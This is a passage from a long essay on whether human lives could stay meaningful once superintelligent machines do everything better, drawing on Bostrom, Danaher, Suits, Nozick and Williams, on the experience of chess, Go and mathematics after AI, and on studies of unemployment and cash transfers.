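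Bostrom also replies to Metz that people who can't produce anything good can still love and appreciate what is good, and that in utopia they would have more of it to love. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", likewise allows a life to be meaningful without producing value. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its competitors. Bostrom's other reply is that the abundant beauty and pleasure of utopian lives might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh these goods against each other, which the book doesn't supply.

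### A father and a better machine

Raising a child is a good test case, because many people think it is the most meaningful thing they do. A father might have a machine that is more patient with his six-year-old daughter than he is, teaches her better, and always knows why she is crying. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* says that even parenting begins to break down as a source of purpose in Bostrom's utopia. People already disagree about cases a little like this one. In a discussion with fellow podcast host Rodriguez, Wiblin described an informal poll about leaving a child with a "supernanny" whom the child found more enriching and enjoyable. About half the people he asked called this good parenting, and about half called it bad.

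Pleasure helps somewhat, since the father can enjoy his daughter's company however little he contributes. Artificial purpose doesn't help, because a person may make things harder for himself for the sake of a game, but he may not treat a child's upbringing as a game. A climber who refuses a helicopter gets cold herself, but if the father refuses the machine's help in order to make fatherhood more of a challenge, his daughter gets worse teaching.

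Purposes that come from other people are a better answer. A daughter who wants her father at the school play wouldn't be satisfied with a machine that looked exactly like him. Bostrom told Bi that there is value in continuing an existing relationship, and that this value would be lost if a machine took someone's place, even if nobody could tell the difference. But this argument applies only to relationships that already exist. A couple deciding whether to leave their newborn son entirely to a machine can't appeal to his attachment to them, because he has none yet, and if the machine brought him up, he might become attached to it instead.

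The couple can reply that being better at the tasks of parenting does not by itself make the machine a better parent for this child. Part of what a child gets from his parents is the love of these particular people, who have built their lives around him. The machine could add to that, and might even love him if it is conscious, but it can't love him on their behalf. So they could let the machine nurse his fevers and teach him fractions and still have a good reason to be there. They would no longer be indispensable, but most parents want their child to be able to manage without them by the age of twenty anyway.

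Chace mentions the further difficulty that bringing up a child takes eighteen years, which is less than a quarter of an eighty-year life but would be little more than 1 per cent of the 1,400 years that Bostrom hopes people could have. Parents remain parents after their children leave home, but even a very happy family is unlikely to give a person enough to do for that long.

### A life of games

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation creates gaps where people no longer achieve anything. According to Scripter, Knell and Rüther extended the idea in 2024, arguing that AI can take away the striving as well as the result, and Rüther argued in 2025 that it can remove several other kinds of meaning too.

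*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that even people who like their work do it within a system that leaves most workers insecure and subject to their employers' arbitrary power. Automation could free them, but Danaher notes that machines able to take over unpleasant work could also take over science and the relief of suffering, which are among the things people would most like to do with their freedom. He once favoured people enhancing themselves to keep up with the machines, but he came to think this uncertain and liable to draw them back into work. He now recommends that people leave such goals largely to the machines and devote themselves to friends, families and games.

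He takes his definition of a game from *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue by Bernard Suits. According to Suits, a game has three ingredients:

1. There is a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it.
3. The players accept the rules because doing so makes the activity possible.

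Playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no larger purpose. The friendships, skills and disappointments in it are real, but its result doesn't make the world better.

Danaher's main argument is that a world of games would let people practise crafts without financial pressure. He says that mastering a skill for its own sake is one of the recognised ways for a human life to go well, and that the need to make money distorts it, as when a furniture maker has to make mediocre tables to pay his rent. Many crafts have nearly become games already, since nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand.

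This argument is persuasive about money, but the need to be useful is a different kind of pressure, and removing it may not help the craft. A chair maker learns what a good joint is partly by seeing which chairs collapse. People could still sit on his chairs in a world of games, so he could keep that standard, but someone whose chairs nobody would ever use might find it harder to say why one was better than another. Danaher also admits that people would still compete for status, which can distort a craft as badly as money does.

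Suits had doubts of his own. The book's hero, the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, plays all summer and is ready to starve in the winter for it. He imagines a utopia in which machines supply every need and people already have all the knowledge they want. He argues that only games would remain. A man who missed building houses could build one by hand, but carpentry would be a game for him because he could have had a house by asking. A woman who missed doing science could ask the machines not to tell her the answer, much as people solve crosswords without looking at the solutions. Near the end, however, the Grasshopper fears that most people couldn't bear to think they were only playing. He has a vision in which everyone alive is playing a game without knowing it, and each person he convinces of this vanishes.

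His fear seems exaggerated for some people and justified for others. A retired man who plays chess every afternoon doesn't vanish when he realises it's a game. But he may have worked for forty years, and he may not think chess is what his life has been for. In a discussion published by IEET, Danaher draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who values games because their difficulty makes success an achievement. Hurka thinks an achievement is better still if the goal is also good in itself, as a cure for cancer is. If Hurka is right, a life of games includes real achievements but not the best kind.

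Astral Codex Ten raises the more practical problem that machines with everyone's genetic data and the ideal training programme could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, so the contest might go to whoever missed the fewest sessions. This would be bad for spectators and for people who hope to win. It would matter less to the thousands who enter a marathon each year knowing roughly what time they will run and that they won't win.

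### The experience machine

A person who can't enjoy a game because it's only a game could ask a machine to make her forget that it is one. Astral Codex Ten suggests spending a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica with little or no memory of utopia. This is close to the experience machine in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things as well as feel that we have done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a world people have made.

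The refusals may partly reflect a preference for the life people already know. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and roughly half said they would stay in it. This weakens Nozick's argument against simulated lives but doesn't refute it, because someone may choose to stay for the sake of friends there whom she believes to be real.

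Most of Bostrom's artificial purposes pass Nozick's test. The woman who climbs Everest on foot really climbs it, and two people playing chess online really play each other. The century spent as Napoleon fails the test because nobody conquers anything. If people know that a purpose is artificial, some of them will share the Grasshopper's fear, but if they make themselves forget, they will be wrong about what they are doing with their lives. Bostrom mentions a compromise that, according to Astral Codex Ten, he should have developed. Some zones would have no machines to rescue anyone, so a climber who fell into a crevasse might really die. The stakes would be real, but someone would have to decide whether to ignore her if she changed her mind and called for help.

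Nozick's result machine is more like a superintelligence than his better-known experience machine is. It would produce in the real world any result that you would have produced yourself. If you used it to feed the hungry, they would really eat. Nozick's complaint about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us", and that is the only complaint that still applies to this one. It is a good reason not to let a machine write your love letters, but it hardly justifies leaving people hungry so that you can feed them yourself.

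### The public square and the last man

Hannah Arendt warned in *The Human Condition* (1958) that automation would free society from labour after it had forgotten what else to do. She divided human activity into three kinds. Labour keeps people alive and never ends, because needs such as hunger always return. Work makes lasting things, such as tables, buildings and books. Action is beginning something new with and in front of other people. She ranked action highest and thought modern life was turning everything into labour.

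Danaher suggests that games would restore the higher activities, because players invent new moves before an audience of their peers. But Arendt's model was the citizen speaking in the assembly of a Greek city, where a speech might lead to a war. Games, by Danaher's own definition, have no such consequences. Politics fits her idea of action much better, and Danaher says that people who don't have to work would have more time for it. Astral Codex Ten also names politics as a plausible source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses. People would still have things to settle, such as whether the zones without rescue should exist, even if a superintelligence could predict every vote. But they would be acting in Arendt's sense only if their decisions took effect, and for that they would need a share of the power as well as a fair share of the wealth.

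Friedrich Nietzsche feared that people might prefer comfort to meaning. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra tries to disgust a crowd by describing the "last man". The last men live long and in comfort. They still work, for entertainment, but take care not to tire themselves. They are neither rich nor poor, and anyone who feels differently goes voluntarily to the madhouse. "We have invented happiness," they say, and blink. The crowd shouts that it wants to be like them.

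Nietzsche may have admired hardship from a distance. Lederman regrets the end of needed work but comes to see that regret as "misplaced machismo", a charge that would also fit Nietzsche. Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Brian O'Connor, defends idleness as a kind of freedom, since an idle person lives as he chooses rather than as an employer or customer requires.

These replies answer the complaint that the last men have it easy, but they don't quite answer Zarathustra's other complaint, that the last men have stopped wanting anything beyond themselves. They ask "What is a star?" and aren't curious about the answer. Comfort doesn't have to have this effect. Darwin's private income meant he never needed a job, yet he spent eight years studying barnacles. But a machine that satisfied every wish as soon as it arose might leave people with no practice in sustaining a desire for something difficult.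 Their lives would have nothing wrong with them by the standard of pleasure, and a desire theorist would also have trouble objecting, because, like the last men, they would have what they want. This counts as a loss only if some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them.

### Being needed and being first

Lederman separates two things that machines threaten, the first of which is the reward of discovering something before anyone else. His example is Robert Falcon Scott, who was devastated to see Roald Amundsen's flag at the South Pole and know he had arrived "without the reward of priority". If machines made every discovery, no person could have that reward again. Lederman used to think this loss would be irreparable, but he changed his mind by imagining that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. He decided that this would not make Fleming's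 life any worse. He concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the lives it saves or the understanding and joy it gives.

The example shows that being first doesn't matter much, but Fleming still found penicillin for himself. The case would be different if the aliens had told him about it. So the example leaves open whether it's valuable to work something out rather than be told, and any such value doesn't depend on being first. A girl who proves for herself that there are infinitely many primes has done something worthwhile, although Euclid proved it over two thousand years ago.

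No longer being needed would be a more serious loss. Lederman thinks that meeting other people's important needs is good in itself, and that everyone should admit we would lose something if it ended, but he denies that it would be a loss overall. He calls it a strange narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering "just because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero". This is convincing about disease, since a nurse who cares about her patients would rather they had never been ill. She can still miss being a nurse, as some soldiers miss their regiments without wanting another war.

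Friendship depends much less on either. People don't choose friends by ranking candidates, and it would be odd to drop a friend after meeting someone wittier. Friends do help each other, and if a machine always helped better, that part of friendship would shrink. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, was disconcerted when a friend said she still preferred telling her problems to him rather than to an AI, because "still" implied that this might change. But people also tell friends things that need no solution, and they want to hear what this particular person thinks, so a friend can be wanted even when their help isn't needed. Bostrom warns that people who grow up with charming artificial companions might regard this attachment to humans as a hang-up. Even if they were right about the value of such companions, they might have no reason to give up their human friends.

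Understanding is even more secure. When a machine proves a theorem first, people who read the proof don't understand it any less. They can lose the skills that understanding requires, as Stiegler feared, but they don't have to. Even if a machine installed the understanding directly, a person would lack only the achievement of having worked it out. If loving what is good can make a life meaningful, as Bostrom holds, friendship and understanding could contribute much of that meaning. They may not be enough on Metz's view. On Wolf's view, they count if people pursue them actively and they are worth pursuing, and hardly anyone denies that they are worth pursuing.

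Coltrane's case is mixed. He wouldn't need to be the best saxophonist to find the music worth playing, but he would want somebody to listen. If everyone preferred music that machines composed for their exact tastes, he could play only for himself and perhaps a few friends. Much of what artists value, apart from being needed or being the best, still depends on other people's attention, and machines could compete for that.

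*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) objects that anyone who worries about our place in a world where machines surpass us has already conceded too much. It recommends building powerful tools for science, medicine and industry instead of machines meant to surpass people in every intellectual capacity. That would presumably leave people with more to do, and the proposal is a reminder that deep redundancy would result from choices. But keeping people needed can't be the only reason to prefer such tools. If a more capable machine could safely cure a disease that the tools couldn't, it would be hard to justify denying patients the cure to protect other people's sense of purpose.

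### Does meaning need death?

According to the Dublin Review of Books, Danaher believes that life would be meaningless if nobody ever died. People have more often feared that death makes life meaningless. Wolf doubts the assumption behind this older fear, since it isn't obvious how living forever could make an otherwise meaningless life meaningful.

The best-known argument that an endless life would be bad is by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He took his example from another play by Čapek, in which an elixir has kept a woman called Elina Makropulos at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. If a healthy person's risk of death stayed at the 1 in 1,400 a year that Bostrom supposes, about four people in five would live another three hundred years, so lives as long as hers would be common.

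Williams thought that what keeps people going is categorical desire, the kind of desire that gives a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel is categorical, while wanting a painless old age isn't, because it matters only if you are going to be old. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. An endless life is good for me only if the person living it is still me and if the life suits the aims I have now.
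2. If my character stays much the same, everything that could interest someone with that character will eventually have happened, and I will be bored.
3. If my character keeps changing, the later life may not answer to anything I care about.
4. So an endless life would not be good for me.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable. A person may want to climb a certain mountain only once, but good meals, music and sex don't permanently lose their appeal if they are spaced out. Bostrom makes much the same point about tea, suggesting that the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. He also told Bi that ignorance might become scarce in a very long life, and that people might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of champagne.

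Tea alone would hardly give anyone a reason to go on living, but Williams's third step is also weak, because people already change a great deal. A woman of seventy may care about nothing she cared about at seven, yet she doesn't think her childhood self had no stake in her future. Each stage of her life grew out of the one before in ways she can understand and mostly accepts. The nurse who upgraded herself until she lost interest in her husband is a harder case, because it's unclear whether she could have accepted the result in advance. A very long life might resemble either case, depending on how the changes came about.

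A machine might also remove the boredom. Williams would not have been satisfied, because he thought Elina's boredom was a kind of perception of how little still connected her to the world. A pill would hide that lack of connection without fixing it. This objection is fair if nothing is left to interest her, but she might be depressed, in which case the pill would let her see the world accurately again.

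In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that people usually drift along doing what everyone does, as if death happened only to others. Someone who faces the fact that she could die at any time sees that her life is hers to make something of. Nobody else can do her dying for her, and even machines that did everything else better could not take it over.

Long life wouldn't threaten this kind of mortality. At the risk of death Bostrom supposes, fewer than one person in a thousand would live another ten thousand years, and anybody might die tomorrow. But the temptation to put everything off could weaken this kind of mortality. So while Williams thinks a person of 342 has nothing left to want, on Heidegger's account she may lack only a clear view of her situation, as people of thirty often do.

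Jean-Paul Sartre objected in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that nobody else can love for me either, so death isn't special in that respect. He also argued that people would be finite even if they were immortal, because choosing one course means giving up others. This seems right. A father who works through the summer when his daughter is seven can't get that summer back, even if they both live forever. An immortal could learn both the cello and the violin, but she could learn only one of them first. Choices like these give a life a shape even if it never ends.

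Even if Williams is right about endless life, his argument does not justify dying at eighty. He thought death was a misfortune for anyone who still had categorical desires, and most people of eighty have some. His argument supports letting people decline further treatment when they have had enough of life. Elina did much the same when she refused a second dose of the elixir, but only after living for more than three centuries.

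## What do people show so far when machines outperform them?

Most of the cases in the debate about meaning are invented, like the father with the better machine. But some people have already had to decide whether to keep doing something after machines surpassed them at it. Chess players faced this choice first, then Go players, and in 2026 mathematicians. Many more people have lost their jobs for other reasons, and researchers have studied how they spent their time afterward.

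### Chess and Go

The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a program on a phone can beat anyone. Many people still play chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, said in 2025 that it had more than 200 million members, though this counts accounts rather than active players. Professionals prepare with programs but make their living by playing one another, and far fewer people watch programs play than watch humans, although the programs play better. So people can love an activity, and pay to watch others do it, even when machines are better at it.

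Chess programs have changed the game, though. Top players spend much of their time memorising openings that computers have found, and organisers search the players for hidden devices. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his time, now promotes a version of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order, so that memorised openings are useless. Suits would have recognised this as players choosing new obstacles after machines made the old ones less interesting.

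Chess is weak evidence about a world in which machines do everything better. Chess players have human rivals and a human audience, and most also have jobs, studies or families in which somebody needs them. A hobby can be very satisfying alongside these things but not be enough to fill a life on its own.

Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and announced his retirement in November 2019. In an interview reported by CNN (2019), he said he had realised that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* quotes his reason, that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had coped with losing to humans, but he could not hope for revenge against AlphaGo as he could against a human rival. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he cried bitterly after losing a final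 to Lee Chang-ho in 2001, then beat him two years later and laughed more than he ever had since taking up the game.

Lee cared about more than rank. In 2024 he told the New York Times that much of the awe people once felt for creativity and originality had vanished. Asia Business Daily reports that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. According to The Decoder, he saw Go as an art and an extension of his character, and said that losing to a machine meant "my entire world was collapsing". This is one man's account, given partly in hindsight. He was 36 when he retired, past the age at which most Go professionals peak, and on Korean television he said only that AlphaGo had influenced his decision. Still, his account counts against Lederman's view that being first hardly matters. Even if no longer being first didn't make Lee's life worse by some objective standard, it took away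 his reason for playing. Very few people are first at anything, so most of us have less to lose in this way.

Most professionals carried on, and they got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen, and gave the human move a score of

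$$100\%-(\text{win rate of the program's move}-\text{win rate of the human's move})$$

The average score of Go players' moves hardly rose for 66 years, then climbed sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Before the programs arrived, the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before scored 0.61 points worse than familiar moves. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and these new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game.

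The players seem to have done more than memorise what the programs played. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games are entirely new by move 21 and nobody can memorise an answer to every position.

The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, has no comparison group of players without access to the programs, and uses a machine's evaluations to measure the quality of play. Even so, it is good evidence against the fear that people stop learning once machines surpass them. It does not show whether the players enjoyed themselves. It also does not contradict Lee, since players could be more original than before while their audience, having seen the machine's moves, admired originality less.

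### A year of proofs

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture open since 1946. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Several of the papers have since needed amendment or retraction, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

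Over a hundred mathematicians described their reactions on the blog Proofs and Prompts, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) summarises some of their accounts. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2022, found that an AI model had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Alain Valette wrote that the questions that had guided 46 years of his career were gone. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, compared his work to an archaeological dig that a rich company had blasted with dynamite before handing over the bones.

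Some of this grief was about careers. Tristan Humbert was applying for research posts and spent the morning rewriting a plan that had become obsolete. Tasmin Chu had a grant proposal due the following week. In a rich society that shared its wealth, nobody would suffer this kind of career loss. But Chu wrote that she was grieving for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem, and money can't replace those. This is the loss of striving that Knell and Rüther predicted.

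Suits's scientist could ask the machines to keep the answer from her, but as Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said, one cannot unhear a spoiler. A mathematician who wants to keep working on a problem would have to avoid her colleagues as well as the machines. Chess players don't have this problem, because two people can still play a new game however strong the programs become, whereas a theorem has to be proved only once. Their experience therefore supports Danaher's hopes for a life of games more than it supports hopes for a life of research.

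She could also work on the problem knowing that the answer exists. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven, starting with the case of cubes. He didn't know that Euler had proved that case over two hundred years before. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and understood that topic much better when he met it at school. He didn't have to be first to learn from the attempt, though he may have had to believe that he could be.

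Many mathematicians have replied that proofs were never their ultimate goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, who call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that students learn by working on problems, and that new ideas become part of mathematics through years of talks, discussions and simplifications. A machine that produces proofs very quickly could damage this process. Duminil-Copin told the press that airdropping somebody on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

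If understanding is the goal, machines have so far left most of the work undone. James Maynard, who signed the declaration, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult. More hopefully, a week after OpenAI published its counterexample in May, human researchers adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, much as Go players had learnt from AlphaGo. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He notes that the proof classifying the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and that interpreting what AI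 produces may take many mathematicians working together.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give people credit for "motivated explanations", as they have for new proofs. This would be a real change. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy calling exposition "work for second-rate minds", and Bessis thinks the best jobs have always gone to those who proved the hardest theorems. But explaining is a secure role only while machines are bad at it, and a superintelligence would presumably write better textbooks too. Mathematicians could still seek understanding for themselves, but other people would no longer need them to explain mathematics.

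Gowers refused to sign because he doesn't think understanding is everyone's main aim. Some mathematicians, himself included, want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that. His group in Cambridge studies how humans find proofs in order to teach computers to do it. Now that language models manage without such insights, he writes that "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared", though he still considers the work interesting and valuable. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that twice a model solved on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on, which he called strange and "not particularly pleasant". So the retreat from proof to understanding will suit some people much better than others. In the same article, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London seems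 quite happy. After a model did routine work in a day that would have taken him weeks, he felt like the conductor instead of the whole orchestra.

These reactions favour the pessimists, but they need some discounting. People who aren't bothered by the news are less likely to write to a blog about it, and most of the testimonies date from the first days of a shock. Much of the anger is also about how OpenAI behaved, not only about being outperformed. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that the company had used their ideas, which it denies, and Maynard blamed "the decisions of humans involved" for turning a possible collaboration into a messy battle. The distress may not fade with time, though, since Lee was still mourning eight years after his match.

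### When the help goes away

Psychologists have begun to test AI's effect on motivation more directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did a short task, such as drafting an email or thinking of ideas, with a chatbot's help or alone, and then did a different task alone. The chatbot improved their work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who had switched from working with the chatbot to working alone felt more in control, but were also more bored and less interested in the task for its own sake. The researchers later put the average fall in intrinsic motivation at 11 per cent and the rise in boredom at 20 per cent.

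This is a small warning about Bostrom's artificial purposes, because doing a task unaided can feel duller after a machine has helped with it. But the experiments lasted minutes, and the participants hadn't chosen the tasks for themselves, as people with artificial purposes would. The chatbot also helped participants, so the experiments can't show how people feel when a machine makes their contribution pointless.

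*Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, by contrast, cites reviews and experiments in which students who learnt with AI became more motivated than those taught conventionally. The two results may be compatible, since a student with a good tutor feels more capable, while Wu's participants had just lost their assistant. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people who play only a passive part in the early, creative stage of a task can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and better writers may suffer more from being left out. Among employees, *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to a moderate change in motivation, which depends on whether people find their work meaningful and feel creative. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, concludes that the effect depends on whether workers experience AI as an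 assistant or as a replacement or a form of surveillance.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes studies in which employees found their work more meaningful when they treated AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. This is the most encouraging result for optimists, but those are the conditions that superintelligence would make hardest to maintain. A human can share decisions with a machine that is better at some of them, but if the machine is better at all of them, keeping the human accountable is either a courtesy or a safeguard against the machine. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode both.

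### Losing the job, keeping the money

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. The team collected diaries, household budgets and official records, and timed people walking down the main street. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though people had more free time and borrowing had become free. Men stopped repeatedly as they walked, and often could not say what they had done all day.

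Jahoda later argued that a job gives people pay, a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, a status and something to do, so the unemployed in Marienthal had lost several things at once. The pay mattered a great deal. Families that the researchers classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult, while the apathetic families had about 19. We therefore can't tell from the men's aimlessness what free time would do to people who were well off.

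The women's experience suggests that being needed matters too. They had also lost their factory jobs, but they still had meals to cook and children to wash. Their days were fuller than the men's, and they walked faster. Yet being needed at home wasn't enough for many of them, who said they would go back to the factory if they could, not just for the money but because they missed the company of others.

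Giving money to people who still have jobs is one way to isolate its effect. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 randomly chosen adults on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. It gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In 2024 the researchers reported that those given $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and that they spent more time on leisure than on any other activity that might have replaced work. They felt less stressed in the first year, but this benefit had faded by the second. The money did not make people idle or transform their lives, which is mildly reassuring about Bostrom's shallow redundancy. However, $1,000 a month is hard to live on, everyone knew the payments would stop, and nobody's work had become unnecessary.

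An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh comes closer to separating the effects of pay from those of work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) divided 745 refugees into a group with paid work, a group that received the same amount of money without working, and a control group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This counts against the view that sharing the wealth would be enough. It also counts against the pessimistic view that people must be truly needed, because the researchers had created the jobs for the experiment. However, the workers may have believed that the jobs were useful, and people in a refugee camp have few other ways to spend their days.

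In 2020, the Austrian employment service began guaranteeing a job to everyone on the site of Marienthal who had been unemployed for a long time. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner compared about sixty participants, some of whom started earlier than others, and found that the jobs improved their incomes and gave them more structured days, more company and more recognition from other people. A choir or a sports club can also provide structure and company, but recognition is harder to provide because it depends on what other people respect.

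Everyone in these studies lived in a society that expected them to work, and a German study suggests that this expectation makes unemployment harder to bear. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a long-running household survey to follow unemployed people as they reached retirement. They became considerably more satisfied with their lives, even though their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after. The likeliest explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to be looking for work. If so, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation, which might disappear once machines did all the work. However, pensioners can also feel that they have done their share, which people born after the last human job could not.
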